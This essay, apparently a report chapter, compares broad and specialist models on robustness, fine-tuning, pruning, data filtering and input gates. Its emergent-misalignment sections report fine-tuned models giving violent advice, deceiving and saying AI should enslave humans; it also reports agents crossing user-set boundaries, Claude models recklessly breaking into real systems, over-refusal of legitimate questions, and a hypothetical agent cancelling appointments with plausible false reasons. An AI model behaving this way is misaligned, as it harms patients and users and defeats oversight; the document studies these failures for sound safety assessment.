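A model may do well after a shift simply because it is better at the task everywhere. Researchers use a measure called effective robustness to separate this general skill from resistance to the shift. It is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution score.

To make the prediction, researchers test a group of ordinary models on both datasets and fit a curve, β, that converts accuracy on the familiar data into expected accuracy on the shifted data. The effective robustness of a new model is then

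accuracy under shift − β(accuracy on familiar data).

Suppose models trained on Canon photographs always lose 12 percentage points on Nikon photographs. A general model that scores 80% on Canon would be predicted to score 68% on Nikon. It scores 74%, and the 6-point difference is its effective robustness. A specialist that scores 90% on Canon and 78% on Nikon has an effective robustness of zero, but it is more accurate on both cameras. A clinic choosing between them should compare their accuracies, since effective robustness is mainly useful for investigating why one model loses less than another.

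The measure misleads when the models had different training data. Suppose we add a model trained only on Nikon photographs and another trained on both, and assume the 12-point loss applies in either direction:

| Training photographs | Accuracy on Canon | Accuracy on Nikon | Effective robustness if Canon counts as familiar | Effective robustness if Nikon counts as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
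| Canon only | 90% | 78% | 0 | +24 |
| Nikon only | 78% | 90% | +24 | 0 |
| Both | 84% | 84% | +12 | +12 |

The Nikon model is as fragile as the Canon model, but it appears extremely robust when Canon counts as familiar because the "shifted" photographs are the ones it learned from. The model trained on both cameras appears robust in both columns, but neither camera is a shift for it.

Shi and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed predicting a model's accuracy under shift from its results on several familiar tests that together cover the training data of every model compared. With this method, the apparent advantage of some well-known general models shrank considerably. Kutlusan and Li's polyp comparison largely avoids the problem because all three models learned from the same medical images and scored similarly on familiar ones.

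### What made CLIP robust?

The best-known case of high effective robustness is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text using 400 million pairs from the web. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differed from earlier models in the amount and variety of its data, its use of text in training and testing, and its training objective. To isolate the effect of text, the researchers recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The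 two models had about the same effective robustness, well below CLIP's.

They then used a more varied set of about 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. A second model, which learned mostly from the images alone, plus simple labels extracted from some of the captions, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

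Earlier research had found that randomly removing training images lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness, so the amount of data didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the training distribution.

This conclusion does not explain why the distribution matters. Their comparison of captions with labels is sound because both models were trained on the same photographs. The comparison between ImageNet and Flickr images is open to Shi and colleagues' objection, because test images that differ from ImageNet may still resemble the training data of a model trained on more varied images.

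### More familiar, or better at the unfamiliar?

Broad training could help in two ways. It might teach a model features that work on new kinds of input, or it might just cover more kinds of input, so that fewer are new to the model. The standard tests for CLIP include drawings of ImageNet objects, which are unusual in ImageNet but common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of images and text from the web used to train open versions of CLIP. About 3.1% of the images in one test of sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had near-duplicates in ImageNet. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data, but 35% of those with no similar image there.

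That correlation does not prove that the similar images caused the success. Common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The researchers therefore changed the training data:

1. They removed redundant images from LAION, which left 199 million.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
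4. They retrained CLIP on what remained.

After this, LAION contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet did. CLIP's advantage should have largely disappeared if it had come mainly from those close matches. CLIP's performance fell on some tests but remained high overall, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not fully explain it.

However, removing the closest matches still left many other drawings in the training data. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group separated photographs from drawings and other artistic images in LAION, and trained CLIP models on each kind. This was a stricter test, because a model trained only on photographs had to recognise objects in a style it had not seen. The group found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on such tests came from having seen images in the same style, and concluded that training on web data had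 created an illusion of generalization.

The two results are compatible. Training on other sketches greatly helps a model recognise what a new sketch shows, even when none of them is a near-copy of it. This fits the cyclone experiment, in which only storms of the same type improved the forecasts.

Kutlusan and Li's study suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. DINOv2 was pretrained without medical images and then trained on the same polyp images as the U-Nets, yet it did better on images from other hospitals. Kutlusan and Li favour the explanation that pretraining supplies general visual skills that a specialist has to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand medical images. On this account, a specialist can learn them well enough for familiar images but not for new ones. They did not test this idea, and it is also possible that training on everyday photographs had prepared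 DINOv2 for differences in lighting, colour and sharpness like those between hospitals.

If the pretraining data included retinal photographs from the camera a clinic buys next year, the service may work well on that camera, which benefits the clinic whether or not researchers would call it generalization. The distinction between familiarity and generalization matters when the camera is so new that no photographs from it existed when training ended. A model that succeeded on earlier cameras because its training data included their photographs may then fail for the first time.

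### Where the remaining failures are

An assessor cannot tell from a lower average failure rate which cases will fail. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 83 CLIP models with 127 other image classifiers on ten visual factors. For each factor, it tested whether a model did better or worse on the affected images than expected from its overall accuracy. CLIP models were generally more robust on six factors, including unusual colours, textures and sizes, but less robust when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible.

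The weaknesses also depended on the source of the training data. CLIP models trained on LAION performed better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's own collection performed better on unusual poses and backgrounds. An assessor therefore cannot assume that two models of the same type with similar average scores have the same weaknesses.

Broad training also did not reliably produce accurate confidence scores. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the others. However, after the models were adjusted on familiar data, their calibration held up reasonably well under shift, so developers can partly correct this problem.

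Replacing a specialist with a broadly pretrained model can thus lower the overall failure rate while creating failures the specialist didn't have. Suppose the safety case for a polyp service depends on the service almost never returning an empty result when a polyp is present. In the 576 images of the two largest outside sets, the plain U-Net never did this, so the rule of three would put its rate at no more than about 1 in 190. The adapted DINOv2 did it 12 times, or about 1 in 48, despite its higher average score. The U-Net's bound is too optimistic, because 300 of the CVC-ColonDB images come from only 13 video sequences and so are not independent.

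Unknown training data makes it even harder to predict where a model will fail. The developer of a specialist model can list the cameras, clinics and patient groups in its data, and an assessor can treat anything else as unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could search for close matches to their test images only because the LAION dataset is public. OpenAI has not released the data used to train the original CLIP, so an outside assessor cannot run the same search. High accuracy on a public test could then mean that the model generalizes well or just that it learned from similar images.

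Access to the data is also not enough to predict where a model will fail, because unfamiliar images are not always difficult. Kutlusan and Li measured how far each test set was from the training images in DINOv2's internal representation. CVC-T was the most distant polyp set and also the easiest. The most distant skin set, PH2, was not especially hard either. An assessor who used this distance to predict failures would have expected the most failures on images that the model handled well.

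Checking for overlap between training and test data is difficult. Kutlusan and Li first compared files byte by byte, which would not have revealed that CVC-T duplicates images in CVC-ColonDB, because the pictures are identical but the files differ. In the breast collection, they removed 114 of 647 images as near-duplicates, and some of the copies they inspected had different expert outlines. These were small public collections that two researchers could examine directly. For a model trained on hundreds of millions of undisclosed images, an assessor may have to collect new test cases from each condition in which the service will be used.

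## Can a system be broad in training and narrow in use?

A service with a narrow use needs less testing, and broad pretraining usually helps it cope with new conditions. One compromise is to start with a broadly pretrained model and then narrow it. A developer can give the model instructions, restrict its outputs, train it further, train a smaller model to copy one of its skills, or remove parts that the task doesn't need. Developers can also leave certain subjects out of the pretraining data.

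### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

Drexler's translation example suggests that some narrow tasks need broad knowledge. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) examined the more basic question of whether a network can learn a narrow skill at all if it is trained only on that skill.

The experiment uses an artificial task built from strings of zeros and ones. For each of four simple skills, the network has to work out whether a different set of four positions, out of 64, contains an odd or even number of ones. A composite skill requires the same for all 16 positions together. Extra digits at the start of each string indicate which skill to use, but the network has to learn which positions matter.

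When the training data included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite skill, none of the 40 did.

The composite skill is hard to learn directly because knowing only some of the positions doesn't help. A network that tracks 15 of the 16 does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose the four that a simple skill depends on, and a network that has learned the simple skills only has to combine four results. This may not be the whole explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer have less room to build one result on another, yet 19 of 40 still learned the composite skill, though more slowly.

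Michaud and his co-authors call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that many specialists train well on data from their own field, and that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a huge text collection. Their experiment also measured only whether networks learned the skill, not how well it held up when conditions changed.

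### Instructions and restricted outputs

The easiest way to narrow a general model is to tell it what its job is. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 open models by giving each one written instructions for 21 narrow roles, then asking unrelated exam questions that it was supposed to refuse. In a harder version, another model reworded the questions so that they seemed to belong to the role.

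In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3 refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of the legitimate ones. Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. The test measures how well instructions keep a model on topic, but because the questions were harmless, it doesn't measure how much damage a model does when it strays.

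Agents can also cross limits that their users set. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave eight models security tasks with stated boundaries. When the only way to reach the goal was to cross a boundary, the models did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. Models with very similar skill could differ significantly in how well they kept to the boundaries. The study was a pilot, so its rates are provisional.

Ordinary software can impose a firmer limit. If the clinic's program accepts only "refer" or "screen again", the general model cannot give legal advice to a patient, whatever it has learned. An engineer can check that program without knowing anything about the model. But the restriction does not control how the model chooses between the two answers. For example, a general model that can read might base its choice on a note printed in the corner of a photograph.

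### How fine-tuning can reduce robustness

Fine-tuning usually makes a general model better at its assigned task, but it can reduce some of the robustness that made the model attractive. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter of a pretrained image network, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was more accurate on average on familiar images (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate on shifted images (59% vs. 66%).

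A small example based on their theory shows how this happens. Suppose the severity of an eye disease equals *a* + *b*, where *a* measures bleeding and *b* measures swelling. A pretrained network calculates the feature

*B*₁*a* + *B*₂*b*,

with *B*₁ and *B*₂ both correctly set to 1. A new last layer multiplies this feature by *v*, which starts at 0. The clinic's training photographs all show bleeding but no swelling, so *b* is always 0.

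Linear probing raises *v* to 1, which gives the right answer for both bleeding and swelling. Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *B*₁ together until their product is 1. If the training steps are very small, *v*² − *B*₁² stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends with *v* at about 0.79 and *B*₁ at about 1.27. *B*₂ never changes, because the photographs contain no information about swelling. The fine-tuned model gives bleeding the correct weight but swelling only 79% of its correct weight. A held-out test on the clinic's photographs would not reveal the error.

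Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first step leaves no error to correct, so the second changes nothing. In their experiments, the two-step method was more accurate than full fine-tuning by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 on shifted ones.

However, leaving the pretrained network unchanged is not always best. In Kutlusan and Li's polyp study, DINOv2 did much worse with only a new output layer than after adaptation. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can work better when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small.

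### Averaging the old and new models

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found an even simpler remedy. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then averaged each parameter with its value before fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the combined model uses

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is usually 0.5.

| CLIP model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted tests |
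|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging the original and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the original one. Averaging two networks that started from different random values normally produces a useless network. The method also needs an original model that can already attempt the task, which rules out many pretrained networks.

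Wortsman and colleagues also found that small choices during fine-tuning can greatly affect accuracy on shifted images. Two learning rates (which control the size of each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 percentage points apart, but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points.

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning still weakens CLIP's robustness, and that existing methods for limiting how far the model changes do not achieve both good robustness and good accuracy on the task. Averaging has also spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of a model from early in fine-tuning, which gives more varied solutions, with those of a later version, which is more accurate.

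Fine-tuning can also increase robustness if developers design it to. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), a network for reading tissue samples originally grouped images by the hospital they came from, and hardly at all by whether they showed cancer. After fine-tuning, it grouped them mainly by tissue type. Eight of the ten most robust models the study compared were fine-tuned. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) found that robustness improved in every model it tested, although the confidence scores of several became less reliable. In both studies the developers knew which differences the model should ignore, which are harder to specify when a clinic doesn't know which camera it will buy next.

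Another option is to leave the broad model alone and build a narrow one on top of it. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) describes a segmentation network that receives both the original scan and features from a frozen general model. These features change little from one scanner to another. With ordinary training, the network relied on the scan and neglected the stable features, because the scan was enough to do well on familiar data. Randomly hiding some of the inputs during training made the network learn to use both. The paper reports strong gains when the hospital, scan type or disease changed. Access to a robust model is therefore not enough, because the narrow model can still learn to rely on other inputs.

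### Distillation and pruning

Fine-tuning leaves the original network at its full size, with many of its other abilities. Distillation and pruning aim to produce a smaller network. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce a large model's answers on the chosen task. In pruning, developers delete parts of the large network and usually retrain what remains.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills were often spread across a network and entangled with one another, which makes pruning difficult. They trained networks on two unrelated families of the odd-or-even skills and tried to keep one family while deleting the other. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the wanted skills, then briefly retrained what was left. Even when they had removed as many neurons as they could without ruining the wanted skills, retraining often restored some of the unwanted ones. In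 other networks, the unwanted skills did not return. The outcome depended heavily on the random numbers used in training, so a developer would need to test each pruned network separately.

The researchers got cleaner results by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

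They also tried more natural tasks. Pruning a general digit network to recognise handwritten even digits took less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach 97% accuracy at a given size. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise in Python code gave a similar result. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so there was no obvious set of neurons to keep for Python.

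These experiments support pruning more as a way to save resources than as a safety measure, because Michaud and colleagues did not check whether the digit and Python models had lost their other skills. They also used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

A distilled student is a new network, so it need not contain all of its teacher's knowledge, but it can inherit more than the developer intended. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which one model's behavioural traits passed to another through data that seemed unrelated to them. A developer therefore can't show that a student is harmless just by checking that its training examples look harmless.

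### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Removing an ability after training is difficult, and a few steps of further training can often bring it back. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered a subject out of the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

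Their most effective method removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on questions about other subjects, including biology. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's performance on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training compute. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute to match the filtered one. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

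This partly confirms Drexler's premise that a system cannot use information it never received. But even small leaks into the training data can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. A user could also supply the missing information in the prompt.

Filtered models can resist deliberate attempts to teach them the missing subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). *DETER* (2026) explores an alternative in which developers keep the unwanted material and periodically use it during pretraining to suppress the subject. The aim is to make the subject harder to teach the model later.

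Filtering removes chosen subjects from a model's training data. The clinic's developer could use a model without knowledge of computer hacking, and an assessor could test whether that knowledge is missing. But the model could still answer questions about history, law and cooking. To limit it to retinal screening by filtering alone, the developer would have to remove nearly everything else, and so lose much of the variety that broad pretraining was supposed to provide.

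### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that never appear in the fine-tuning data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

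It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the answers seem to reveal, as well as from their content. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly malicious either. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test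 that measured only refusals.

The effect also occurs outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment.

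To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, active in all the misaligned models they examined, seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this explanation, pretraining teaches a model to represent malicious characters, and narrow fine-tuning makes one of them more influential. In one case, fine-tuning on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

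Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for models fine-tuned on sound advice on the same subjects. The researchers then found web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains. Training on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. The effect therefore depends on the form or wording of the examples as well as their subject.

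### How general is the effect?

Susceptibility varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards, their score is

(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

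A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models trained on good answers scored near zero.

The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The fine-tuning method modified only some parts of Qwen3.8's unusual network, which may explain why so little changed. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079, but it scored 0.425 for deception. If half of a model's answers to such questions had been deceptive before fine-tuning, that score would mean about 71% were deceptive afterwards. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect a loss of ability, since it became noticeably worse at ordinary tests.

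Other studies question how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended strongly on minor properties of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning itself disrupted DeepSeek-V3.1. One measure of the model's robustness fell by about 35% whether the training code was secure or insecure.

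There is also no simple way yet to train a model on the narrow task without the side effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared different training schedules but found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. It also found that the original model's internal activity could be used to predict which questions would later produce misaligned answers, which might help evaluators decide what to test.

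Emergent misalignment shows that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour outside the task, but it does not show this for specialists trained from scratch. A network trained only on retinal photographs has no malicious character to bring out and no language in which to express one. The strongest results also come from deliberately flawed data, so a clinic that fine-tunes a general model on carefully graded photographs has less reason to worry. It still needs to test the model's behaviour outside the task after each round of fine-tuning if that behaviour could appear in the finished service.

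### Incompetent and competent failures

A specialist model used outside its range usually fails by doing its own task badly. The U-Net outlines the wrong patch of tissue, or the weather model predicts that a strong cyclone will weaken. The harm can be terrible, but it is limited to what a wrong outline or forecast can cause. A broad model can make the same mistakes, and it can also fail by doing something else well. For example, GPT-4o's advice after fine-tuning was more dangerous than gibberish because it was coherent.

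The difference is greater when a model can act. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests, pursuing their assigned tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that the systems were real.

A narrowly trained system can still pursue the wrong goal competently. The CoinRun agent had learned only to play the game, yet it skilfully ran to the wrong place. But its skills were useless outside the game, so it could do little else. The potential harm depends on which skills still work when the goal is wrong, and on what the system is allowed to do with them.

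Suppose the clinic connects a general agent to its booking system and asks it to shorten the waiting list for specialists. The agent might cancel appointments for patients with borderline results and write a plausible reason in each file. Someone who regraded a sample of photographs might find nothing wrong with how the agent read them. To find the problem in advance, testers would have to create situations in which the easiest way to reach the goal breaks a rule, as *ScopeBench* did. A random sample of ordinary cases may contain very few such situations.

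If the same model can only answer "refer" or "screen again", it cannot cancel appointments, and any misalignment can show up only as wrong referrals. Testers can count those the same way they count a specialist's mistakes.

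## Can a service be kept within the conditions it was tested for?

If unfamiliar cases cause most of the failures, a service can refuse to answer them. Engineers state the operating conditions and add an input gate, which checks each case against them and hands over those that don't pass. In the clinic, a patient whose photograph fails the check goes to an eye specialist. A brittle model can then stay in use, provided the gate works and the handover is safe.

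### What a gate is worth

In the earlier example, the clinic had started visiting care homes. Tested kinds of case added at most 0.1% to its failure bound, and photographs from an untested spare camera, 1% of the total, added up to another 1%. Now suppose a gate catches a share *c* of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the familiar ones. Then

failures among submitted cases ≤ *W* × *e*(in) + (1 − *c*) × *q*

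and

cases referred elsewhere = *c* × *q* + *r* × (1 − *q*).

If *c* is 90% and *r* is 5%, the bound falls from 1.1% to 0.2% of submitted cases, and the gate refers about 5.9% of all cases to a specialist.

The gate refers 1,755 out of 30,000 patients, and most of those referrals are unnecessary because 1,485 of the patients have photographs of a kind the model was tested on. The bound also leaves out the specialists' own mistakes. If they misjudge 1% of the patients they receive, that adds failures for about 0.06% of all patients.

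The 90% is the weakest part of the calculation. By the rule of three, a gate that caught 30 out of 30 unfamiliar photographs would support that figure only if the 30 were a random sample of the unfamiliar cases the clinic is going to see, and nobody can collect photographs from a camera that hasn't been built. An expert could look through 3,000 current patients and find about 30 unfamiliar cases, but they would represent only the kinds that occur now.

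Once someone has graded such photographs, they are better used to test the model itself. If the model makes no errors on thirty photographs from the spare camera, the bound falls at least as far as it does with the gate, and the clinic doesn't have to refer anyone. A gate is most useful for cases the developer can't collect, but its catch rate is also hardest to establish for those cases.

### Rules and confidence thresholds

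The simplest gate is a list of explicit rules. For example, software can read the camera model from the photograph's file and reject anything from the spare camera. An engineer can verify this rule without any unfamiliar photographs, and it rejects no photographs from the approved camera. But the rules catch only what somebody thought to list, so a photograph of a patient with a rare second eye disease would still pass.

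Developers therefore add checks that use the model itself. The most common is a confidence threshold. The model scores each possible answer, and the check rejects the case if the highest score is too low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such checks on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the checks also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

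If the clinic's gate performed equally badly, its failure bound would be about 0.7% instead of 0.2%. The gate would still refer about 5.4% of patients, so the clinic would make nearly the same number of referrals for less than half the benefit.

A model's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input resembles its training data, because it measures how sure the model is about which of its known answers to give. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs may be very confident about an aeroplane if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. Conversely, some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a model trained on ImageNet is unsure which one to name, even though the photographs come from the same collection as its training data.

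Language models can have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It was right about 96% of the time on familiar material, but confidence checks let through more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

### Distance and disagreement

Another check measures how far a new image is from the training images in the model's internal representation. This works only if that representation records whatever makes the new image different. Li and colleagues trained a small network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and it represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats. The distance check separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

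A network trained on a narrow task has fewer distinctions to learn, so a gate that relies on it may have less information for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied data generally improves detection, but their best test still could not separate some unfamiliar images from familiar ones using the largest version of DINOv2. The gate and the diagnostic model don't have to share a network, so a developer could build the gate on a broadly pretrained model and use a specialized model for the diagnosis.

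The developer of a distance check also has to decide which differences it should count. Li and colleagues found that using only the most informative parts of the representation raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the parts that were best for detecting one collection of unfamiliar images made the check worse at detecting others. To choose well, the developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

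A third approach is to train several models and reject cases on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' retinal networks suggest that this can help, since their scores diverged on a new type of camera. However, models tend to agree more as they receive more training data, sometimes even on unfamiliar inputs. In theory, unlimited familiar data would remove the disagreement entirely, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues found that a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew.

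### Teaching a model what is unfamiliar

Developers can also add an "anything else" category and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the added category because they resemble cups. It did much worse with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

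A related method trains the model to give uncertain predictions for a collection of strange images. In one experiment, this improved detection of new kinds of object in most tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar objects that had undergone ordinary changes. In the clinic, such a model could be less accurate on images from a new camera.

Modelling the familiar data directly and rejecting anything improbable can fall short, as a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose the brightness of familiar photographs averages 0 and that of unfamiliar ones averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar photographs treats readings of −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although only the second is likely to come from the new source. A check based on this model has an AUROC of about 0.86. Rejecting the brightest photographs would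 give 0.92, but the developer would have to know that the new source was brighter.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not be a perfect detector of mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that a model may classify an unfamiliar input correctly, and rejecting it then only reduces the service's availability. The model may also misclassify an input very similar to its training data, and a gate based only on unfamiliarity will let that mistake through. The most distant polyp images in Kutlusan and Li's study were also the easiest, so they are an example of unfamiliar inputs that a gate would reject unnecessarily.

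Li and colleagues count it as an error when a confidence check rejects a familiar but ambiguous image, because the image is not out of distribution. But a clinic may want the check to reject that image, since a model is more likely to get ambiguous photographs wrong. A confidence threshold can therefore be poor at detecting images from new cameras but still useful for catching mistakes on familiar ones. The developer can measure how well it catches these mistakes by testing it on familiar photographs, for which correct answers are available.

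Making a model more robust can also make it less useful for detecting change. Developers want a retinal model to respond to disease and ignore the camera. The better they succeed, the less its answers and confidence will indicate which camera took the photograph. This does no harm while the answers stay correct, but if a later camera hides small haemorrhages, the model may report a healthy eye with no sign that anything has changed. A separate check on the equipment would still detect the change of camera.

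### Rejected photographs in Thailand

An early field study showed how much trouble a gate can cause in practice. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined a Google system that screened for diabetic retinopathy in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system either graded each photograph or rejected it as too poor to grade.

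The system rejected about 21% of 1,838 photographs. Many clinics did not have a room they could darken properly, so the photographs were often less clear than those used in development. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. The rejections frustrated nurses when they thought they could read the photographs themselves, and nurses spent time trying to take better ones.

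The designers intended the system to be cautious, but its rejection rate depends on the data it receives in deployment as much as its error rate does. A developer who measures a rejection rate *r* of 5% on good photographs may find it four times as high on photographs taken in a bright room. For 30,000 patients, a rejection rate of 21% means 6,300 referrals, and the patients who find it hardest to travel may never see the specialist.

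### How Waymo's operating conditions grow

A self-driving taxi has to check its operating conditions while moving, and it can't hand a difficult stretch of road over to a specialist. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Regulators and the company each set some of the conditions under which the taxis operate.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where Waymo's robotaxis may drive. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV widened the permitted area on 21 November 2025. Until then, the permit had covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. The permit sets an outer limit, and Waymo did not say when it would start driving in the new areas. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets requirements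 for charging passengers, and it approved a further Waymo filing in August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

Within those limits, Waymo sets its own limits on place, type of road and weather. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), by November 2026 it had opened freeways to its driverless taxis in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo says it checks each new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria before release, and makes a safety case for driving without a person at the wheel.

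### What 271 million miles cover

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's figures, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

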